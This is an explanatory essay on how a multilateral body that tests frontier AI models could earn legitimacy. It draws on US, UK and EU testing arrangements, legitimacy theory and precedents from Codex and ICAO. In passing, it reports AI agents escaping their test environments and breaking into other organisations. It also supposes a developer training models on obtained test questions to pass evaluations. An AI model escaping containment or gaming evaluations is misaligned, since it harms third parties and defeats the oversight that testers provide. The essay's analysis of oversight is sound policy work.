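# Consultation and Legitimacy in Multilateral Bodies That Evaluate Frontier AI Models

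## Who tests frontier AI models for governments today

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, and several governments now have offices that test them. These governments worry that a model that helps defenders find software flaws can also help intruders, and that one that helps students learn chemistry can also help poisoners. Each government tests under its own law and draws its own conclusions.

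A shared evaluation body would test models, or set the rules for testing them, on behalf of several governments. If its technical decisions were binding, governments or developers would have to follow them even when they disagreed. Such a body would need legitimacy, which can mean either that it has the right to decide or that the people it affects believe it does. One way to earn legitimacy is consultation, which means asking those affected for their views before making a decision and responding to what they say. No such body exists yet for frontier AI, and the existing offices differ widely in what they can demand and whom they can bind.

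### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model from helping with dangerous requests, such as training it to refuse them.

DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre and presented in October 2026, is a typical case. The questions concern "dual-use" chemistry, in which the same procedure can produce useful or harmful materials. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts curated the questions, PhD-level reviewers checked them, and Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the set. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Scale also compared the models' ratings of how dangerous each question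 was with experts' ratings. The ratings differed considerably, and in most cases the models answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use. The test therefore measured both capability and safeguards, but it is less certain how much the results show about real danger. The researchers wanted to know how far a model helps a novice, and correct written answers are only indirect evidence of that, since the novice still has to make something work in a laboratory.

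Scale withholds the test questions from model developers. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on questions they have seen before without being any better at the subject. Governments want their own tests partly for this reason. Because the questions are withheld, outsiders, including other governments, cannot easily check whether they are good.

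AI agents, which carry out many steps without human prompting, are harder to test. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and only a record of every step will reveal the mistake.

Government testers depend on developers. Only the developer can supply a model before its release. Testers also need a version with weakened safeguards, because a refusal to answer a question about nerve agents doesn't show whether the model could answer it, and someone may later find a way around the refusal. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the US announcement of May 2026, confirms that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards.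 Testers need the ordinary version as well to check whether the safeguards work. Some tests also require classified knowledge, because the details that separate a textbook answer from real help with a weapon are often secret. The US agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from across government take part.

Some evaluators want to go further and do embedded evaluation, which means working inside the company for an extended period with employee-like access to internal models, systems, staff and documents. The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of any tester described here, but at the end of 2026 it was still asking experts what access an embedded evaluator should have. Its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026 for a workshop in January 2027, lists as open questions whether access should extend to training data and incident records,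 how long it should last, who settles disputes over the scope of the assessment, and on what grounds a company may redact the report.

### Methods, thresholds and verdicts

A shared body could make three kinds of decision. It could set a test method by choosing the tasks, whether safeguards are on or off, the number of attempts, and what counts as success. It could set a threshold, the result that triggers a consequence such as a duty to report, stricter security or a delay. Or it could judge a particular model by applying a method and a threshold to it and announcing whether it reaches the threshold.

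Choosing a test method, setting a threshold and judging a particular model require different amounts of trust. The choice of method is largely measurement science, and the method applies to all developers. A threshold depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, which no experiment can determine. DualChem, for instance, yields a figure of 67% for the best models but doesn't establish whether that is too high. A verdict on one model affects one company, possibly days before a launch, with a great deal of money at stake.

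The United States has recently given its security agencies responsibility for the testing method, the capability threshold and the verdict on individual models for one kind of risk, the ability of models to carry out cyberattacks. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It requires the National Security Agency (NSA) and other departments to develop a classified benchmarking process and set the level of capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director has the final word after consulting other officials. A developer can then ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition.

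That verdict imposes little on the developer, which may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The secrecy matters more for anyone outside the US government. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts the classified US process with the European Union's AI Act, which has public classification criteria. A company can read the European criteria, but the order lets US agencies decide how much of theirs to share.

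### Testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

The table gives the position of the four main bodies in early December 2026.

| Body | Must developers take part? | Whom can it bind? | Can a result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | No, it tests by agreement | Nobody, beyond what a developer has agreed to | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No, it tests by agreement | Nobody, beyond what a developer has agreed to | No |
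| EU AI Office | Yes, if they offer models in the EU | Developers, under EU law | Yes, within the EU market |
| The Network | No, and governments join by choice | Nobody | No |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the centre later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models.

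Forty evaluations are good evidence that developers will hand over their models without a legal duty to do so, but weaker evidence that the tests influence developers' decisions. NIST did not report how many models developers changed or delayed after a test, and it described the intended effect as "voluntary product improvements". A company that receives a bad result can fix the model or release it unchanged. The renegotiation is another reason for caution, because the terms of access changed with the administration's priorities, and a foreign government that relied on CAISI's tests would have had no say in the change.

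The June order kept testing voluntary. Under Section 3(c), its testing provisions cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Breaking Defense (2026) nevertheless reported that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. Both can be true if the report refers only to the benchmark, which the NSA must maintain whether or not any company cooperates and could presumably run on any model already on sale. Nothing in the order would force a developer to hand over an unreleased model. In early August a White House official said that the framework was complete, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the administration then chose not to release it to the public.

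After the president told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. The halt in publication is better supported than the claim about reporting lines, because Congress began asking about it in August. It also matters more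 to other governments, which cannot rely on findings they cannot read.

The administration has meanwhile backed checks that companies arrange for themselves. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page voluntary accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises as a set of internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing has left if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders. The accord's milestones do not address this question, and the government has not said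 how it will monitor compliance.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more funding than the American centre but no more power to compel developers. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes the institute's agreement with Microsoft, which covers ways of evaluating high-risk capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards, and research on how conversational systems deal with users in sensitive contexts. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, explained that a company would volunteer because testing for national security risks depends on expertise that only such institutes and the agencies they work with have. The chance to learn something about its product that it could not find out alone gives a developer an incentive to take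 part, but that incentive weakens when the finding is likely to be unwelcome and a launch date is close.

### The European Union's powers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, works under the AI Act, which requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU to be transparent and mitigate risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can avoid these powers only by staying out of the EU market.

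So far the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It sent more in October, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents escaped their test environments during the summer and broke into other organisations. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. They also objected that the most demanding duties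 depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify those claims.

Sources disagree about how far the law applies before a model is released. Stan's article describes the power to evaluate as applying before release. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers read the Act even more narrowly, as covering only models already on the market. If the official is right, European power is weakest when the American and British agreements are most useful, while a developer can still change a model that nobody outside the company is using.

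The Commission's authority is also limited by territory. It can keep a model off the European market and fine the company, but it cannot stop the company from selling the same model in Japan or the United States. No other government has to accept its findings.

### The Network

The closest thing to a shared institution is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It was formed in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego, where the United Kingdom also became coordinator, according to the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

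The Network does not bind its members or developers. Of the three kinds of decision, it deals only with the first, and only by giving advice. It completed its first guidance document around a meeting in Seoul in 2026, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the contents as recommendations for third-party evaluators. The Network has not announced a common threshold or a verdict on a model that members would have to respect.

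The Network's members describe its purpose somewhat differently. The British announcement emphasizes trust and a shared scientific understanding. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents CAISI as the founder and says US participation aims at practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This difference is manageable while members exchange methods, but it would be harder to manage if the Network's decisions could delay an American product. China, where several leading developers are based, is not a member, so even if the Network had binding powers, those developers' own government would not be part of it.

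### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a US developer finishes a model with strong hacking skills. Before the launch, it gives the American testers a version without safeguards. The model falls just short of the threshold on the classified benchmark, so officials tell the company that the model is not a covered frontier model, and the company sells it worldwide. The AI Office then evaluates the version on sale in Europe. It uses different tasks, allows more attempts at each, and concludes that the developer has underestimated a serious risk. It orders the company to restrict the model in the EU.

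Even if both teams worked carefully, their methods may have measured different things, one government may set a lower threshold, or their experts may have interpreted similar results differently. Europeans cannot find out which, because the American benchmark is secret. The developer, with a turnover of €20 billion, risks a fine of up to €600 million if it ignores the AI Office. It could withdraw the model from Europe and lose those customers, or weaken the model everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions. In the second case, a European decision would change what Americans can buy even though their own government raised no objection. President Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies, and Bloomberg noted that the expected proceedings could raise tensions further.

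If the verdicts were reversed, the NSA would designate the model as covered and ask for 30 days with it, while the AI Office would see no reason to intervene. No American rule would oblige the developer to wait. It might wait anyway, because the US is its host government, the government in whose territory it is based, and has other ways to put pressure on a company that refuses. In either case, the developer would choose between the two verdicts by comparing penalties and political favour, and there would be no agreed procedure for finding out which test was better.

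## Why governments and companies accept decisions they did not make

A shared evaluation body could settle a dispute between American and European testers only if the losing side followed its ruling. A government might comply because it fears penalties, or out of self-interest, if it expects to gain more over the years from having one trusted verdict than it loses when a ruling goes against it. But interests change, and threats against a powerful state are often empty. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) argues that moral reasons to comply can keep support steady when interests shift. These reasons have to be "content-independent", meaning they apply whether or not someone likes a particular rule. For example, a club member who agreed to the rules when he joined has such a reason to follow even the ones he finds pointless.

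### Consent, right and belief

A body has legal consent if states set it up through the recognised procedures of international law. It has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide, and sociological legitimacy if people believe it has that right. A body can have any one of the three without the others.

The United Nations Commission on Human Rights had legal consent, but its claim to judge other countries was weak and few people believed in it. Governments elected its 53 members under its rules, from slates that regional groups put forward. The members included states notorious for abusing human rights, and Libya held the chair in 2003. In 2005 the UN Secretary-General called for a smaller council to replace the Commission.

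A testing body could have its members' consent and the public's trust even though its verdicts on one developer deserve no deference. This could happen if ministers and newspapers trusted its reports because they look precise, while the developer had secretly obtained the test questions and trained its models to pass. People in another country might also disbelieve a body that does careful work because most of them think it serves a foreign competitor.

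Consent is weaker evidence of legitimacy than it seems, even when every government has signed. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a government which violates its own citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on. Weak democracies often have little choice but to join. A small country's membership in the World Trade Organization is hardly voluntary, because leaving would impose serious costs. The same would be true of a country that needed the shared body's approval to get access to the best models. Requiring every state's consent would not solve the problem, because it would give tyrannies a veto.

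### Participation, results and procedure

Much of the research on why people accept international bodies starts from a distinction that the political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew for the European Union. As Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) describe it in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, the Union could earn its authority through democratic participation by the people (input) or by solving problems for them (output). This account leaves out the process between the two, which Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls a "black box". She adds a third criterion, "throughput", for the quality of that process, and judges it by efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation with interested groups.

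For an evaluation body, input would mean that elected governments agreed to its mandate and have a say in its thresholds. Output would mean that it catches dangerous models and lets harmless ones through. Throughput would cover the daily work: whether testers follow the published protocol, whether outsiders can see what they did, and whether anyone listens to a developer who says a test went wrong.

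Results are an unusually poor source of legitimacy for a body that evaluates AI models because its successes are hard to see. If it delays a model and no disaster follows, the delay may have prevented one, or the model may have been harmless all along. A central bank, by contrast, can point to the inflation rate. A testing body would have to rely more on procedure, at least until it had built a record that others could check. A biased or careless procedure would give the losing side a reason to reject even a correct result, though a good procedure would not make up for a bad test.

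### A standard for bodies above the state

Buchanan and Keohane looked for a standard less demanding than full justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and would never agree on an institution if they insisted on full justice. They start with ongoing consent, which they require only from democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. Members could give it by reaffirming the treaty periodically. A body could meet this condition without China, although it would then have no obvious way to test unreleased Chinese models.

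They add conditions about what the institution does. It must be minimally morally acceptable, meaning it does not persistently violate basic human rights such as physical security. A body that tests software would rarely come close to doing so. The "comparative benefit" condition is harder to meet. An institution has to provide something that people cannot get otherwise, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better. The alternative here is national testing plus voluntary exchange through the Network, so a shared body would have to improve on that enough to justify what governments give up.

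An institution has integrity when its conduct does not diverge grossly from its own procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone, who found that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in the 1990s relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An evaluation body would lack integrity in the same way if it applied its threshold strictly to a small company and leniently to one whose host government paid a large part of the body's budget.

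Each of these conditions that an institution meets strengthens the case for supporting it, but none is strictly necessary. An institution that lacks integrity may still deserve support if it protects people from something terrible and nothing better is available.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an institution meets the conditions for legitimacy, because insiders know far more about it. Buchanan and Keohane's standard of transparency therefore requires an institution to justify its more controversial policies publicly and to ensure that information reaches people who may want to challenge its goals or the choice of whom it answers to. They note that the World Bank was highly accountable for a long time, but to its largest donors. Outsiders may presume that an institution is illegitimate if it keeps refusing to release the information they need, much as a buyer suspects a used car when the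 seller won't let a mechanic look at it.

AI testers have to keep their questions from developers and dangerous answers from attackers, which is hard to reconcile with transparency. Buchanan and Keohane allow for this secrecy because they treat transparency as a very strong presumption that other considerations can override. They also concede that negotiators tend to posture when they bargain in public. But the need to hide a question about nerve agents does not justify hiding how many questions there were, how often the test gives a wrong result, or who chose the threshold. On their standard, a body would need a separate reason to keep each of those secret.

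### Notice, participation, reasons and review

Lawyers have approached the same problem through the rules that restrain public agencies at home. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) identified a growing body of such rules in global institutions, but stressed that it was not yet unified. Their 2004 working paper of the same title applied the idea to both treaty organisations and informal networks of national officials, such as the Basel Committee of bank regulators. An AI testing body set up without a treaty would therefore still be expected to follow such rules.

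Suppose the body wants to raise the number of attempts a model gets at each hacking task. Notice means publishing the proposal and the supporting data before the decision. Participation means that governments, developers and independent researchers can respond while the text is still open. The body must then give its reasons for the new number and answer the serious objections. Review means that somebody other than the original decision-makers checks whether the body kept to its mandate and its evidence, and can send the decision back.

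Each duty depends on the others. Nobody can comment usefully on a proposal they haven't seen, and a reviewer without written reasons can do little more than guess. Buchanan and Keohane also suggest adapting "notice and comment" procedures from domestic law, because public justification achieves little if critics cannot respond in time.

Domestic courts can usually enforce these duties against an agency. A global body may not answer to any court, in which case the strength of its duties depends entirely on its charter and its members.

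### Whether procedure can replace a vote

Voters can remove a government they dislike, but they cannot remove the director of an international testing body. A company or citizen who submits comments to such a body still has no vote on the result. The chain of delegation from a voter to a tester would run through a parliament, a minister, a national delegate and a committee. Buchanan and Keohane accept that the public's influence becomes merely nominal somewhere along such a chain, and that international institutions make the chain longer. On this view, consultation could even do harm by making officials appear to have a mandate.

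Buchanan and Keohane reply that there are no global elections, and no worldwide public that is used to settling common questions together. If only democratic authorisation could justify an international body, no such body would qualify, and powerful states would go on making decisions that affect everyone else. National democracy also gives no vote to foreigners affected by its decisions. If American officials decide that a model is safe to sell worldwide, for example, Kenyans live with the consequences. Procedures open to outsiders give them at least a way to object. Buchanan and Keohane think such procedures also serve some of the values behind democracy, including equal regard for people's interests and collective deliberation.

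*Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz 2016) likewise holds that international institutions can have a degree of legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement. These arguments support a body with a narrow mandate that democratic governments can revise or withdraw, but they do not show that sound procedure is as good as a vote. They also weaken as the body moves from measuring models to deciding what risks a society should run.

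### Value judgements inside technical decisions

Experts have a strong claim to decide how to test a model. Few ministers can tell whether a hacking task is realistic, and a minister who wants to protect a national champion has a motive to misjudge this. But experts have no special authority over how much risk other people should accept, so a natural compromise is to let governments set the acceptable level of risk and let experts choose the testing method.

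The compromise is imperfect because choices of method also contain value judgements. For example, a test might count a single successful break-in as reaching the threshold. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, testers who allow only one attempt will miss the danger nine times out of ten. If they allow 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). But with 20 attempts, a weaker model that succeeds only 1% of the time would also reach the threshold in about 18% of tests (1 − 0.99²⁰), and its developer might face a delay because of one lucky attempt.

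Whether 20 attempts is the right number depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous model compared with holding back a fairly harmless one, which no experiment can settle. A government that fears attacks on its hospitals may weigh these errors differently from one that hopes to catch up in AI. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk: the evidence someone should demand before accepting a claim depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong.

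Politicians would choose the number of attempts badly, and they could adjust it to suit a particular company. It is more defensible to let experts make such choices if governments have said beforehand which error worries them more, and if the experts publish the trade-off in a form that governments can understand and overrule for future tests. This arrangement fits Buchanan and Keohane's demand that an institution's goals stay open to revision. Its weak point is the first condition, because governments often prefer not to say how much risk they accept, and the experts then have to decide for them.

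### What survey experiments have found

To test whether people care about procedure, results or both, several research teams have given randomly chosen groups different descriptions of an international body.

Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. They asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 10, their confidence in the UN's work on conflict, its work on climate change, and the IMF. Some respondents first read a short positive statement, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, while a control group read nothing. The table gives the average gain in confidence over the control group, across all three areas.

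| Quality in the statement | Procedure or performance | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens democracy within countries | Performance | 0.528 |
| Decides efficiently | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Decides transparently | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Distributes benefits equally | Performance | 0.383 |
| Solves problems effectively | Performance | 0.368 |
| Gives members an equal say | Procedure | 0.256 |

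All six effects were statistically significant, so neither procedure nor performance alone accounts for confidence. The effects were modest, about half a point or less, but one sentence gives people very little information. The largest effect was roughly equal to the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF in the control group.

Five of the six statements raised confidence in the IMF, two raised it in the UN's security work, and none had a significant effect for climate. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may expect more of bodies with more power to make binding decisions, which would mean higher demands on a body whose test results were compulsory. They also suggest that people know less about the IMF, so new information changes their minds more easily, which fits the results equally well.

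Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority May ...*, directly varied an international body's power to bind countries. They described a "Global Climate Conference" to 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. The conference decided by either consensus or majority, and its decisions took effect either automatically or only after the national legislature approved them. Respondents generally understood that automatic decisions left their country with less control, but the researchers found no significant difference in how legitimate people considered the conference.

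This is weaker reassurance than it seems, because the results are consistent with no difference but also with a shift of more than ten percentage points in either country. Between the least and most powerful versions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the probability of agreeing that the conference has an important role ran from −13 to +5 percentage points in the United States and from −3 to +15 in Germany.

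Withdrawing consultation may matter more than never having offered it. Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, studied the makeup of national delegations to climate talks, using participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In Gampfer's (2013) summary, *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, participants rated the talks about the same whether they saw a delegation of officials only or one that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. When the researchers told participants that such outside members would lose their seats the following year, ratings of transparency, representation and effectiveness fell dramatically. Announcing their addition raised ratings substantially. The design may explain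 some of this, since a question about a change draws attention to it. Still, a testing body that opened its drafts to comment and later stopped could expect a worse reaction than the small difference between the two delegations suggests.

None of these experiments shows how a government or a company would behave. The participants were ordinary citizens who risked nothing by their answers, and nobody asked them to accept a ruling against their own country. The experiments also used different measures, and Anderson and colleagues object that confidence is not the same as legitimacy, because someone can trust an institution to do its job while denying its right to do it. Public opinion may still influence governments indirectly, since a minister in a democracy will find it easier to accept an unwelcome verdict from a body that voters respect. A developer answers to investors and customers, and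 has lawyers to advise it on the consequences of defiance. Better evidence of its acceptance would be whether it postpones a launch after a bad result, and whether it hands over its next model as willingly as the last.

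## How governments bind themselves to a technical committee's decisions

Governments can commit more or less firmly to a technical committee's decisions. Suppose the experts at a shared evaluation body recommend that testers give every model 20 attempts at each hacking task instead of one. If this is only advice, members can ignore it without giving a reason. Under a "comply or explain" rule, a member that keeps to one attempt has to tell the others and explain why. Under tacit acceptance, the new number takes effect unless enough members object by a deadline. A binding majority vote is the firmest commitment because the new number applies even in countries that voted against it.

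Bodies that deal with whaling, food, aviation and the ozone layer have worked under such rules for decades, and in that time governments have lost decisions they cared about. How those governments responded is the best evidence available on how well each rule binds governments.

### Advice that governments ignored

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits for the governments that have joined a 1946 treaty, and a Scientific Committee advises it. In 1982 the Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. Its scientists then spent years developing a formula for how many whales hunters could take without endangering a population, and recommended it unanimously. When the Commission declined to adopt the formula in 1993, the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned. He asked in his letter why the Commission kept a scientific committee if it treated unanimous advice with contempt.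 The Commission accepted the formula in principle a year later but has never used it to set a commercial catch limit.

The International Whaling Commission broke no rule by ignoring its scientists. They had calculated how many whales could safely be caught, but many governments objected to commercial whaling at any level. An AI committee could waste its work in the same way by refining a test of models' hacking ability for governments that would not delay a domestic model whatever the result. Members could reduce this risk by stating, before the work starts, what they would do in response to each possible finding.

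One resignation is weak evidence that technical advice generally fails, since governments follow much of it without anyone noticing. Advice is most likely to fail where experts and governments disagree about which question matters.

### How voluntary food standards gained legal weight

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies created in 1963, writes international food standards, including limits on drug residues in meat. Independent experts assess the safety of each drug, and member governments then set the limit. The governments try to reach consensus but can decide by a simple majority vote.

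The limits were not binding on Codex members, as a British agriculture minister, Angela Browning, told Parliament in October 1995 (Hansard, 1995). But the World Trade Organization's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement, had already made them harder to ignore when it came into force that January. Food rules that conform to Codex standards are now presumed to comply with trade law. A country with stricter rules needs a scientific justification, which other governments can challenge before a WTO panel. This is a form of comply or explain in which the panel decides whether the explanation is good enough.

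Codex kept its simple-majority rule even though losing a vote could now have legal consequences. In July 1995 its members voted 33 to 29, in a secret ballot, to adopt residue limits for five growth hormones used in cattle, as Bevilaqua recounts in *The Codex Alimentarius Commission and its Influence*. The European Community had banned such hormones since 1988 and kept its ban. The United States and Canada took the dispute to the WTO, whose Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the Community had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. It also held that WTO members need not always conform to Codex standards. The Community kept the ban even after the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs in 1999.

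Codex members had a related dispute over limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that increases milk production in cows, but they did not settle it by voting. The limits had reached the last step before adoption by 1995 and stalled there for lack of consensus. They were still there 20 years later, after the experts had assessed the hormone for the third time, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015).

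Codex members again had to choose between deadlock and a vote over ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner. Mediation failed. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission (2011), the European Union complained of irregularities in the mediation and doubted that it had always been neutral. The industry group HealthforAnimals reported that members voted at their 2011 session against settling the matter by vote.

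A year later Ghana asked for a vote on the limits, and the EU asked for a secret ballot. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), members agreed to a secret ballot by 92 votes to 41, then agreed to proceed to a vote by 68 to 64, and then adopted the limits by 69 to 67. Seven members abstained, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have been tied. A two-thirds rule would have required 91 of the 136 votes cast.

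The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations about the Codex limits on ractopamine residues. The Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012) notes that the opponents also included China, India and Russia, so the limits lacked the support of several of the world's most populous countries. In 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), the EU argued that a standard meant to apply everywhere must be acceptable everywhere. Draft conclusions in the Council's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012) say that slim majorities undermine the credibility of Codex standards. The conclusions also support keeping the European ban, citing persistent scientific uncertainty and public concern about animal welfare.

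The Americans thought that the experts had settled the science and the remaining objections were mostly not scientific. The EU replied that Codex manages risk and should weigh every relevant factor, including non-scientific ones. A vote could not resolve this, because the two sides disagreed about which questions Codex had the authority to decide. Each also had trade interests. *Codex Votes 69-67 to Advance Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*, in Food Safety News, explained that a Codex limit would make it easier for meat exporters such as the United States, Brazil and Canada to challenge foreign bans. The EU would probably have kept its ban even after a heavy defeat, but the two-vote margin made the ban easier to defend.

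The United States has raised similar objections. It welcomed the ractopamine result but told Codex that votes should be a rare exception to consensus. In another case, the Codex Alimentarius Commission recorded that the United States objected when members adopted a set of guidelines by 46 votes to 16, saying that countries had not had time to consider the legal effects under WTO agreements. Governments on both sides of the ractopamine dispute have therefore been uneasy about majority votes with legal consequences they did not choose.

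Consensus, however, lets a government obstruct the science as well as the decision. At the 2012 session, the EU and others opposed asking the experts to assess another growth drug, zilpaterol. According to USDA, they argued that an assessment would waste money because the EU would block consensus on any limit. The United States objected that nobody should judge the drug before the experts had studied it. Members followed a UN lawyer's advice and put zilpaterol on the list for assessment. A testing body could avoid such disputes by letting its experts study any risk within their mandate, whatever members later decide to do about it.

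The Network's guidance on testing is now voluntary, but it could follow the same path as Codex standards. If a trade agreement or national law began to treat compliance with the guidance as proof of a careful evaluation, a member could face legal consequences for departing from guidance it had never agreed to follow. Members would do well to settle a voting rule before that happens.

### Tacit acceptance in aviation

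The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices on matters such as pilots' licences and aircraft airworthiness. Most members could not study every one closely, and they do not have to approve each one.

A new ICAO standard usually starts with a group of experts, who send a proposal to the Air Navigation Commission. According to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, the Commission has nineteen members with qualifications and experience in aeronautics. Governments nominate them, but ICAO expects them to act independently and not to represent any state. Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* describes how the Commission reviews the proposal, sends it to governments and industry for comment, and revises it. The Commission can only recommend the result to the ICAO Council, made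 up of 36 governments elected by the full membership, which decides whether to adopt it.

Article 90 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, requires two-thirds of the Council to vote in favour of a standard to adopt it. The Council then sends the standard to every member. It takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council allows one, unless a majority of members register their disapproval. With today's membership, 24 governments can adopt a standard for all 193 members, and 97 would have to object to stop it.

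Because silence counts as consent, slow or indifferent governments don't hold up the rest. ICAO moves far more slowly when members must act. In October 1989 they approved an amendment to the Convention that would enlarge the Air Navigation Commission from fifteen to nineteen members. By June 2003 only 96 states had ratified it, too few to bring it into force. A new technical standard typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption. That would still be slow for AI, since developers can release several generations of models in that time.

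Tacit acceptance gives the Council a great deal of power, so its composition matters. The Convention requires members electing the Council to give adequate representation to the states of chief importance in air transport, the states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and all major regions. An AI body could likewise reserve seats for host governments. These seats would give the hosts influence over a proposal, but they could block it only if they held more than a third of the votes.

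A member that accepts a standard by silence can still depart from it without anyone's permission. Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or considers different rules necessary, must notify ICAO of the difference immediately, or within 60 days if ICAO has amended the standard. The Council then informs every other member. The exception is the high seas, where Article 12 applies ICAO's rules of the air directly.

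A government can keep a rule that differs from ICAO's standard, but its airlines may lose routes as a result. Members have to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only when the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. If an aircraft falls short of an airworthiness standard, its certificate must list the details, and the aircraft needs permission from each country it enters.

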